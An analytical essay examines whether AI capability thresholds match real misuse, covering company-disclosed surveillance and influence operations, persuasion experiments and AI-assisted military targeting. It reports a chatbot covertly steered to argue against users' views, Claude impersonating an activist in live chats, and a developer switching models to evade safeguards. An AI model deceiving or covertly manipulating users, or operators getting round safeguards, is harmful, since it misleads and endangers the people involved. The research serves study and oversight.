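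OpenAI saw no sign that the tool ran on its own models. The model most often named in the code for the analysis was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. According to The Star's *OpenAI bans accounts appearing to work on a surveillance tool* (2025), Meta replied that its model, if involved, was probably one of many available to the users, including Chinese models. In June 2025 OpenAI also banned Chinese-language accounts for activity that included surveillance-themed research, which it described in *Operation "VAGue Focus"* (2025).

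OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes further cases. One user, probably connected to a government body, asked for help with a proposal to compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning when "high-risk" Uyghur-related people travelled. Another asked for project plans for a "probe" that would scan six social media platforms for political, ethnic and religious content. Neither asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring. A third user asked it to identify the organisers of a petition in Mongolia, but ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not include their names.

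Some of this work moved to models that no American company could switch off. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish reports on a campaign to silence critics. The reports mentioned 300 operators in one province, experiments with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and a wider use of AI for monitoring and profiling. When ChatGPT refused to help plan an influence operation against a Japanese politician, the police apparently carried it out without its help.

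By June 2026, users with apparent links to Chinese public security were asking ChatGPT for a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send risk alerts. ChatGPT gave them about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

In October 2025, OpenAI judged that it was seeing individual users rather than large-scale adoption by institutions. Anthropic's 2026 cases look more institutional because they include daily pipelines and a bureau manual. The difference may reflect a real change over time, but the comparison is weak because the two companies have different users and select their own cases.

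### What the absence of Fable and Mythos proves

Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's report involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. One working surveillance platform in Mali is enough to show that an operator can do serious surveillance work without the developer's best model, whether or not the reported cases are representative.

It doesn't follow that operators preferred the weaker models or that stronger ones would add nothing. For any class of model, the number of published cases is roughly

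*N* = *A* × *b* × *d* × *r*

where *A* is the number of attempts at misuse, *b* the share that get past access rules and safeguards, *d* the share of those that the company detects, and *r* the share of detected cases that it publishes. With 100 attempts and shares of 20%, 25% and 20%, readers would see one case. A low value for any of the four could explain why they saw none for Fable.

There is good evidence that access to Mythos and Fable was limited. Anthropic did not offer Mythos to the general public. Fable 5 launched only in 2026, and in June the US government ordered Anthropic to shut off access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Whitehead, *US Government Orders Anthropic to Shut Off Access to Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Fable was generally accessible by September, but operators had less time to misuse it than they had with older models.

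Safeguards also affected the choice of model, at least for cyberattack skills. Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities and gave up when the model's protections spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Strict safeguards on the top model can therefore shift misuse to less protected models. A surveillance operator who needs only translation and sorting would lose very little by switching. But Fable's stricter protections against hacking may not have applied to surveillance, and Anthropic doesn't report how Fable responds to a request for a dossier on a dissident.

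An "ordinary" model can still be a strong one. Chinese labs put great effort into copying Opus, and operators linked to Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude between May and July. The use of Llama 3.1 8B in the "Peer Review" code is better evidence that a small model may be enough for analysis, although OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had deployed that tool or how well it worked.

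Building software may depend more on capability. One consultant probably could not have built a national interception platform with a much weaker coding model. But a capability threshold on programming would have the same problem as one on translation or sorting, because nearly every business customer wants that skill.

### What the companies do not see or publish

Anthropic selected notable cases, so readers can't tell from them how common surveillance is among Claude's users or which governments do it most. Most of the surveillance cases concern China and Iran, where Anthropic does not permit access. Both Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Chinese developers, and OpenAI presents its reports as part of a case for "democratic AI". These facts give the companies reasons to publish some findings sooner than others, though they don't make the cases false.

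The reports also cover only what a company counts as misuse. A government whose contract allowed it to analyse people's messages would not appear in them, even if its work closely resembled a banned account's.

Anthropic has high confidence in linking the two Iranian units to security bodies, medium confidence that the briefings for Chinese officials came from a contractor, and low confidence that a contractor, rather than a state security agency, was behind the Uyghur operation. Some of the evidence is what users typed. One user claimed to be an information security officer for the Chinese state, and others told Claude to use official Chinese terminology. Such clues are useful but fallible, since a contractor looking for work has an incentive to exaggerate its government connections. The figure of 6,388 people profiled in Iran is likewise the unit's own count.

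Anthropic refers to its own investigations but doesn't explain what first drew its attention to any of the operators behind the surveillance accounts. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether its methods catch most such users or only the careless ones. Klein told Axios that some operators move to open-source models when safeguards or bans become too inconvenient, and after that Anthropic can't observe them.

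Anthropic learned of two cases only because Chinese AI companies were secretly passing their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, forwarded a request from a user probably affiliated with the Chinese military, who supplied footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether one tracked person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers building a police case-management system, including a tool that compared people's movements with police records by national ID number. The users in both cases thought they were using Chinese models.

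## Influence operations and political persuasion

Researchers can measure persuasion directly, which they cannot do for surveillance. If political harm grew with how far a model shifts people's opinions, a threshold like Google's for harmful manipulation would make sense. Recent experiments give this idea some support, but the influence operations that AI companies have caught give it much less.

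### How persuasive models are in conversation

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and two other universities, compared models with skilled human persuaders. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a person, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic.

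The models were more persuasive than every group of humans, moving opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary crowd workers, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person.

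Most of the advantage seems to come from how much a model can write. The models averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims.

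In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7p, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21p.

Five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points among people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

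An earlier study bears more directly on compute thresholds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a 1.6-point increase in persuasion. But among models post-trained by commercial developers using their own methods, size had no reliable relationship with persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness.

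Extra training for persuasion mattered more, at least for small models. The researchers built a reward model, which predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would change the participant's mind most. This raised the persuasive effect of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.5 × 10²³ operations to train, less than a tenth of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. A developer's test before release therefore can't set an upper limit on how persuasive an open-weight model will become, because anyone who downloads the model can add a reward model too.

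Models prompted to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models prompted only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point in every test. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

### Persuasion in everyday chatbot use

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to a paid conversation about politics or charity. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot's owner tries to persuade people who are using it for other things. The worry is realistic, since in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

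The researchers recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a custom chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned participants to three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

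Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert effect equals about 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the effect of the open conversation equals about 21 points.

Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The average effect can be split into two factors:

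average effect = share of people reached × effect on those reached

0.034 ≈ 0.51 × 0.068

Here 0.51 is the increase in the share of people who heard the assigned argument at least once, so limited reach explains only a factor of two in the tenfold difference between covert and open persuasion. The remaining factor of five comes from how little of the argument those people received and how long ago they received it. A typical covert conversation had 54 words in sentences that named the policy, compared with 212 in the open one, and some participants had read theirs weeks before the final survey.

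Participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings for persuasion received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions did not clearly move further. The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it, although members did not use it less.

The experiment probably overstates the danger in some respects, because Velez and colleagues chose a policy on which few people have firm views and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. But it may understate what a determined company could do, since the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions and told it to be subtle. They also note that even a very small effect could matter in a close election.

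Most influence operators have a harder time reaching people than a chatbot's owner does, because they have no users of their own. They must get their message into other people's feeds, newspapers or private chats.

### How far real operations spread

Investigators commonly rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published at the Brookings Institution in 2020 before joining OpenAI. In Category One, content stays in one community on one platform. In Category Two, it reaches several communities on one platform or one community on several platforms, and in Category Three it reaches several communities on several platforms. In Category Four, mainstream media pick it up, and in Category Five, prominent people amplify it. In Category Six, it leads to a policy response or another concrete action, such as violence.

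None of the first five operations OpenAI disclosed scored above Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. Some more recent operations scored higher. The last two cases in the table come from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), and the others come from Anthropic's September 2026 report.

| Operation | Who was behind it | Main use of AI | Category |
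|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political posts | A local marketer, client unknown | Writing tweets in batches of 50 | One |
| Network of 70 fake news sites | A French advertising agency, clients unknown | Writing and rewriting articles | Two |
| Impersonation of an Iranian activist | People linked to the MEK, an exiled opposition group | Live chats, profiles and posts | Two |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Officials of the United Arab Emirates | Briefings, profiles and UN testimony | Three |
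| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | A Russian-speaking media coordinator | Scripts, posts and staff management | Four |
| "Bogus Bylines" | Operators from Iran, possibly for hire | Articles by fake journalists | Four |
| "Dark Clark" | Operators from Russia | Reports to superiors and some forgeries | Five |

An operation's rating depended little on how much text it produced. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake commenters promoted them, but real readers mostly ignored the articles. The Russian-speaking coordinator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Wagner mercenary group had founded in 2017. The station broadcast the material daily on FM, and local news outlets also carried it.

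The Kenyan operator asked for posts that would look like spontaneous public opinion. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The same person used the same template to promote retail brands. Anthropic found no sign that the political posts reached real people beyond the network's own fake accounts and local influencers.

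These five operations all used Anthropic's ordinary models, yet their ratings ranged from One to Four. The obvious difference between the lowest-rated and highest-rated operations is that the highest-rated one had a radio station.

"Dark Clark" is the hardest case to reconcile with the expectation that harm rises with model capability. Its operators controlled the Social Research Center, a supposed Latin American think tank with a fictitious leader called Mia Clark. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of the centre's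 published work was original research by local employees who apparently did not know that they worked for Russians.

The group's forgeries did the most visible damage. During protests in Bolivia in May, it released fake audio of a state water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government issued a denial. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) also describes fake recordings in which Ukraine's consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians. Tests of a chatbot's persuasiveness do not cover the voice generators needed to make such clips.

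The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. The articles often drew few comments or reactions, so the Category Four rating reflects where they appeared more than how many people they convinced.

### Harm that the Breakout Scale misses

The scale measures spread, so a high rating is weak evidence that an operation changed minds, and operations that control a media outlet will rate highly. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) writes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains in question.

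An operation with a low rating can also cause serious harm. The MEK-linked operators had Claude read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy the activist's style and hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that an AI was involved. The network also collected data from more than 500 social media channels and grouped people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political views and arrest history. Iran punishes links to the MEK severely, so the conversations could endanger the contacts even if nobody was persuaded. The operation rated only Two because it spread mainly through the group's own media and supporting accounts.

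The UAE campaign targeted diplomats and legislators. Its operator ran about 300 fake influencer accounts, profiled 18 members of the European Parliament and compiled files on UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. The operator also used the identity of a Sudanese human rights organisation and wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council. Neither speech mentioned the UAE. Anthropic says in its overview that ghost-written testimony was delivered in a live session, but says in its account of the case that it cannot confirm the testimony reached its intended audience. It rated the campaign a Three because it could not show broad public attention or an effect on policy. The number of platforms the two speeches appeared on would matter little if they did influence a UN debate.

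The companies also assigned the ratings themselves and chose which cases to publish. They often detect and ban an operation while it is still being set up, which keeps its rating low. The contrast between the Kenyan posts and the radio station is suggestive, but seven selected cases can't establish how an operation's reach depends on the model.

### Whether a persuasion threshold would help

If a developer set a threshold at persuading people better than expert humans in a text conversation, today's ordinary models would already have crossed it. Hackenburg and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the models' average.

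The developer could then train the model to refuse to argue for political positions, but that would also affect students, charities and honest campaigns. It could instead shorten the model's replies, which removed the model's advantage over coached debaters in the experiment, but users would lose detailed answers on everything else. Either safeguard would hinder somebody who wanted to persuade voters one conversation at a time, but would have done little about "Dark Clark", where the model mostly wrote office reports.

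Persuasion is still a better candidate for a capability threshold than surveillance, because a more persuasive model is more useful to someone holding deceptive conversations, as the MEK-linked network was. If more operators move from posting to chatting, the persuasion experiments will become a better guide to real harm.

Most of what was wrong with the documented operations was that they hid who was behind the text. If the UAE had submitted the same criticism of the Muslim Brotherhood to the UN under its own name, that would have been ordinary diplomacy, and a model would have needed just as much skill to write it. The operation was deceptive because it presented a party to the conflict as an independent local witness. A test of the model can't detect this, because it depends on who pays for the text and whose name goes on it.

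Models do make deception easier. Investigators could spot traditional bot farms by their repetition, but The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) argues that AI has eroded this advantage. Operators still make other mistakes. The French agency's sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, and all 70 shared the same hosting.

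A more persuasive model helps an operator who already has millions of listeners or users far more than one whose posts nobody reads. So a persuasion threshold makes most sense for chatbot companies, which have the reach that most covert operators lack. For everyone else, I expect rules on who is speaking and who is paying to work better.

### Election and advertising law

Political advertising law already works this way in the European Union. Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025, covers paid messages and campaign material designed to influence an election, a referendum or legislation, whether or not anyone used AI to make them. Each advertisement must carry a label and disclose who sponsored it, how much they paid and whether it was targeted. Advertisers need a person's explicit consent to target them online with their personal data, and may not profile people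 by characteristics such as religion or ethnicity. In the three months before a vote, advertising firms may not serve sponsors from outside the Union. (The AI Act's entry on systems meant to influence elections is a separate rule.)

On paper, the regulation covers foreign sponsors, because it applies to any political advertisement directed at people in the Union. A French agency that took money to influence a European vote through fake news sites would also be located where a regulator could enforce the rules. But much of the system relies on sponsors declaring themselves, which covert operators won't do. Personal opinions are exempt, and a fake account looks like a person expressing one until someone finds the payment behind it. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the Union rather than comply, so open campaigns have lost a channel that many covert operators never needed.

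More than half of the US states have laws on election deepfakes, which are realistic but false recordings or images. Most of these laws apply for a limited period before a vote and either ban deceptive material about candidates or require it to be labeled. Texas passed the first in 2019, making it a crime to create and publish a deceptive deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to harm a candidate or influence the result.

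Courts have struck down some of these laws. Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a Kamala Harris campaign video using an imitation of her voice, challenged two laws that California passed in 2024. A federal judge struck down both in August 2025. The judge ruled that the law against distributing deceptive election content violated the First Amendment, and that the law requiring large platforms to remove or label such content conflicted with the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. A challenge to Minnesota's law failed at an early stage that year on procedural grounds, without a ruling on whether the law was constitutional.

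Even where these laws stand, they would miss most of the operations described here. The invented journalists, fake grassroots posts and Bolivian water recording didn't depict a real candidate. A state prosecutor is also unlikely to arrest an anonymous operator in Russia or Iran. The easiest people to reach are domestic and use their own names, as Kohls did.

The federal rule on AI voices is narrower but sturdier. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, so automated calls that use one generally need the recipient's prior consent. Weeks earlier, voters in New Hampshire had received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the primary. The Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant responsible, $6 million for falsifying the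 caller ID, and the telephone company that carried the calls paid $1 million. A state jury later acquitted Kramer of criminal charges.

The 1991 act covers calls from abroad to people in the United States, and the Commission can put pressure on the American companies that connect them, so the act is more useful than the deepfake laws against foreign operators. However, the ruling concerns voice calls, while the persuasion experiments and most of the documented operations used text.

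Older American laws apply to foreign influence operations because of who sponsors them. Foreign nationals may not spend money on American elections, and people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government generally have to register. In September 2024 prosecutors charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, over a scheme that secretly sent nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company to publish videos by American commentators. The two employees remained at large, but YouTube removed the company's channel the same week.

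## Intelligence analysis and military targeting

Laws against covert influence depend on identifying the customer. In intelligence and military work, the developer usually knows who the customer is, because it or a partner company has a contract with the agency. Any harm then depends on what the agency does with the model.

Suppose an analyst has 5,000 intercepted messages and wants to find the people who run an arms-smuggling route. A language model can translate the messages and summarise each conversation. It can link records, for example by matching a nickname in one chat, a phone number in another and a signature on a shipping form to the same man. It can then rank the leads by how often each person turns up near a shipment, and propose a few people or buildings for the agency to watch or raid, or to bomb in a war.

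As with surveillance, these are skills that ordinary customers need too, so testing each one separately would give a developer nothing to restrict. The separate scores would also reveal little about the whole process. If each of the five steps is right 95% of the time, errors are independent and nobody catches them along the way, the chance that all five are right is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

so nearly one proposal in four rests on a mistake. Tests also normally supply documents that are correct. A model that perfectly summarises a ten-year-old record will pass on anything in it that has since become false.

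A chatbot's error nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship, according to a CNN report summarised in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly stated that the cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials checked the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

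CNN relied on four people familiar with the episode, and the military did not comment. If their account is right, the formatting step caused much of the harm by making a chatbot's guess look like an ordinary intelligence product, even though no capability test would treat formatting a report as dangerous.

The same skills are equally useful to adversaries of the United States. Schuler also describes an Iran-linked user who used Claude to help build software that tracked American naval forces from public information. Anthropic disrupted that operation because of the user's identity and purpose.

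### Maven and the pace of the war on Iran

The US military used AI for targeting on a large scale in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Its main tool was the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Maven also identified the friendly unit best placed to hit each target and generated options for the attack, including its direction and munitions.

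Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank them. Planners click and drag in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. According to Albergotti, Claude plays a supporting role by quickly scanning and summarising relevant documents.

Other accounts disagree about Claude's role. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* cites a source close to Anthropic who also said that Claude did not draw up target lists. But The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

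The disagreement may be partly about wording. If a model summarises the file on a building and Maven ranks the building partly on that summary, the model has influenced the target list without writing it. The source who defended Claude was close to Anthropic, and the reports that credit Claude with 1,000 targets may have confused it with Maven as a whole. None of this shows that Claude handled the file on the school in Minab.

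The pace of the strikes is less disputed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. That is one target every 86 seconds on the first day and an average of more than 400 a day over the month.

These figures count strikes, many of them on targets that planners had chosen well in advance. Albergotti explains that the US has compiled a list of fixed sites, such as military bases, over decades, and that military lawyers scrutinise it. But an old entry needs to be checked again shortly before an attack. If each check took half an hour, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours.

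Maven greatly shortened the planning, but checking targets still depended on people, and the military had few specialists to do it. US Central Command, which ran the war, had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). Even the old team, working around the clock, could have checked only 480 targets a day at half an hour each.

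### Three explanations for the Minab strike

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports 156 civilians killed, including 120 children, and Torpey reports at least 123 children killed. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

Every serious account cites outdated intelligence as a factor. The school stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and US databases listed the whole compound as military. Walls and separate entrances had apparently cut the school off from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows playground markings and a soccer pitch. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

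In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the human analysts who had missed these signs. Officials also told The New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. The US military has made similar mistakes that could not be blamed on Maven. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians.

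CNN's sources put more blame on commanders. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior officers bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the officers did this for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform.

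Reports of over-reliance on AI came mainly from Bloomberg's September investigation. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven too much. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidate targets, and the software recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag outdated records or contradictions, though it is unclear why.

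A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that there was no evidence its software was at fault, and that the company was not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for detecting flaws in it. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The feature has reportedly caught some anomalies. This suggests that such a check was technically possible before the strike, but not that Palantir had promised one.

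The accounts from CNN and Bloomberg are not fully consistent. Better software would not have helped much if the platform displayed warnings and commanders dismissed them, but better software or training might have saved the school if users waited for a warning that Maven could not give. Both could be true if different people saw different screens, though outsiders would need the Pentagon's records to know.

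On the public evidence, the false record came from people, and AI's most likely contribution was to turn that record into a strike faster and make staff less inclined to question it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up errors caused by unchallenged assumptions. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. That is compatible with all three explanations, since a person can approve a bad recommendation.

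A more accurate vision model might not have prevented the strike either. Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, but recognising a building in a picture is a different task from knowing that it has become a school. Albergotti argues that more AI could have helped, because a closer comparison of images or an internet search would have exposed the mistake. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The same model could therefore make a strike more dangerous or safer, depending on whether staff use it to find targets or to challenge them.

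Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven's introduction reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A rise in civilian deaths does not by itself show that the software caused it, because the number of strikes and the staff available to check them can change at the same time.

### What the Pentagon has not published

The military had evidence almost immediately that it had struck the site of the school, a US official told the Associated Press (2026). An officer from outside Central Command then investigated and, according to lawmakers, submitted a first report in April. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released any findings.

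Cohen also reports that by early July nobody had ordered a Defense Intelligence Agency review of the strike. The agency's analysts almost always review all the relevant images and intelligence after a notable strike. One official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, while another source said the two could have run at the same time.

AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that in September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime. Torpey adds that the mission faulted the US for failing to do everything feasible to verify the target. The mission did not need to know how Maven worked to reach this legal finding. The public still lacks an official account of what Maven displayed about the site, who approved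 it, and whether any language model processed its file.

### From bought data to a profile

An agency can also use these methods on its own country's citizens, and in the United States it can buy much of the data it needs. Phone apps and websites collect data on their users, and commercial brokers, whose customers include government agencies, combine it into individual profiles. Two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, want limits on this practice. They describe it in a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, filed with their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026).

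The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in 2021 that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, a product that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see every tracked device inside it and follow one of them elsewhere. Another broker, X-Mode, sold military customers data from a weather app and popular Muslim prayer and dating apps. Several Pentagon bodies have also bought records that can reveal which websites Americans visit.

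Location records often come without names, but that offers little protection. Take a city with a million phones, where one in 5,000 spends its nights on a particular block and one in 200 spends its days at a particular office. If home and workplace are unrelated, the expected number of phones that do both is

1,000,000 × 1/5,000 × 1/200 = 1

and a property record or staff list may then supply the owner's name. An analyst could do this by hand for one person. ACLU and CDT argue that AI makes it possible for whole populations.

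The model is useful mainly because it can read records in different formats. It might connect a phone's Friday visits to a mosque with its owner's posts about a protest, then find a colleague who attended the same protest. Each record may be lawful to hold, and some may be public, yet the resulting file could include the person's religion, politics and friends. This kind of profile can also include people who have never posted anything, unlike the earlier example of sorting 10,000 posts, which needed only each author's own words.

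AI analysis can also be wrong. Suppose an agency looks for 100 dangerous people among a million, using a model that classifies both dangerous and harmless people correctly 99% of the time. It will find 99 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 10,000 others, so only about one flagged person in 100 is dangerous. In the US, police relying on faulty face recognition matches have made at least 12 publicly known wrongful arrests.

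The brief's evidence on data purchases is strong because much of it comes from the agencies' own letters and memos. Its evidence that the agencies already use language models to build mass profiles is weaker. It cites AI tools that review students' posts for the State Department and analyse drivers' travel patterns for border agents, but these examples do not establish what kind of model the tools use. The ability to combine the records clearly exists, though, and the brief argues persuasively that purchase rules do little to restrain it.

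### The government's legal case

The Pentagon insists that it wants AI only for lawful uses. According to the ACLU and CDT, which oppose its position, the Pentagon holds that existing law already governs what agencies may collect. Limits on a wiretap apply regardless of what software is later used to analyze the transcript. Other buyers can purchase commercial data, and one can reasonably ask why an American agency should be barred from seeing data that a foreign agency could buy.

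Agencies also have a constitutional argument for buying location data without a warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needed a warrant to obtain seven days of a suspect's phone location records. The Defense Intelligence Agency considers this a "narrow" decision that does not address purchases. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, has suggested that intelligence collection may qualify as a special need that requires no warrant, or that the seller's consent may be enough.

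Agency policies add some protection. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps American location data in a separate database, which staff may search only with internal approval. A 2016 Pentagon manual lets staff intentionally collect publicly available information about Americans, including information for sale, if they reasonably believe it is necessary for one of the department's functions. Under a 2024 policy from the Director's office, agencies are to limit sensitive data as far as is feasible and consistent with their mission.

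The two sides mainly disagree about whether combining lawfully obtained records can itself be an intrusion. The government focuses on how it obtained each record, while ACLU and CDT focus on what the complete file reveals. ACLU and CDT read *Carpenter* better on this point, because the court worried about how cheaply officials could reconstruct a person's movements. But *Carpenter* concerned records that the government had demanded, so it does not settle the question for records bought from a willing seller.

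### American rules that depend on use

Four sets of US rules apply to intelligence or military uses of AI. None depends on how capable the model is.

| Rule | When it applies | What it requires | Left to the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (1978) | Certain kinds of surveillance and searches for foreign intelligence | Generally a court order to target someone in the US; under Section 702, court-approved procedures for targeting foreigners abroad | Choosing individual foreign targets under Section 702 |
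| Executive Order 12333 (1981) | Intelligence activities, including much collection abroad outside the 1978 act | Procedures approved by the attorney general for information about Americans | Judging whether its work needs the information |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions | "Appropriate" human judgement over force; senior review of certain autonomous weapons | Deciding what is appropriate; waiving the review in urgent cases |
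| National security AI framework (2024) | Listed uses of AI in national security | Bans on some uses; testing, training and oversight for high-impact ones | Classifying its uses; granting waivers |

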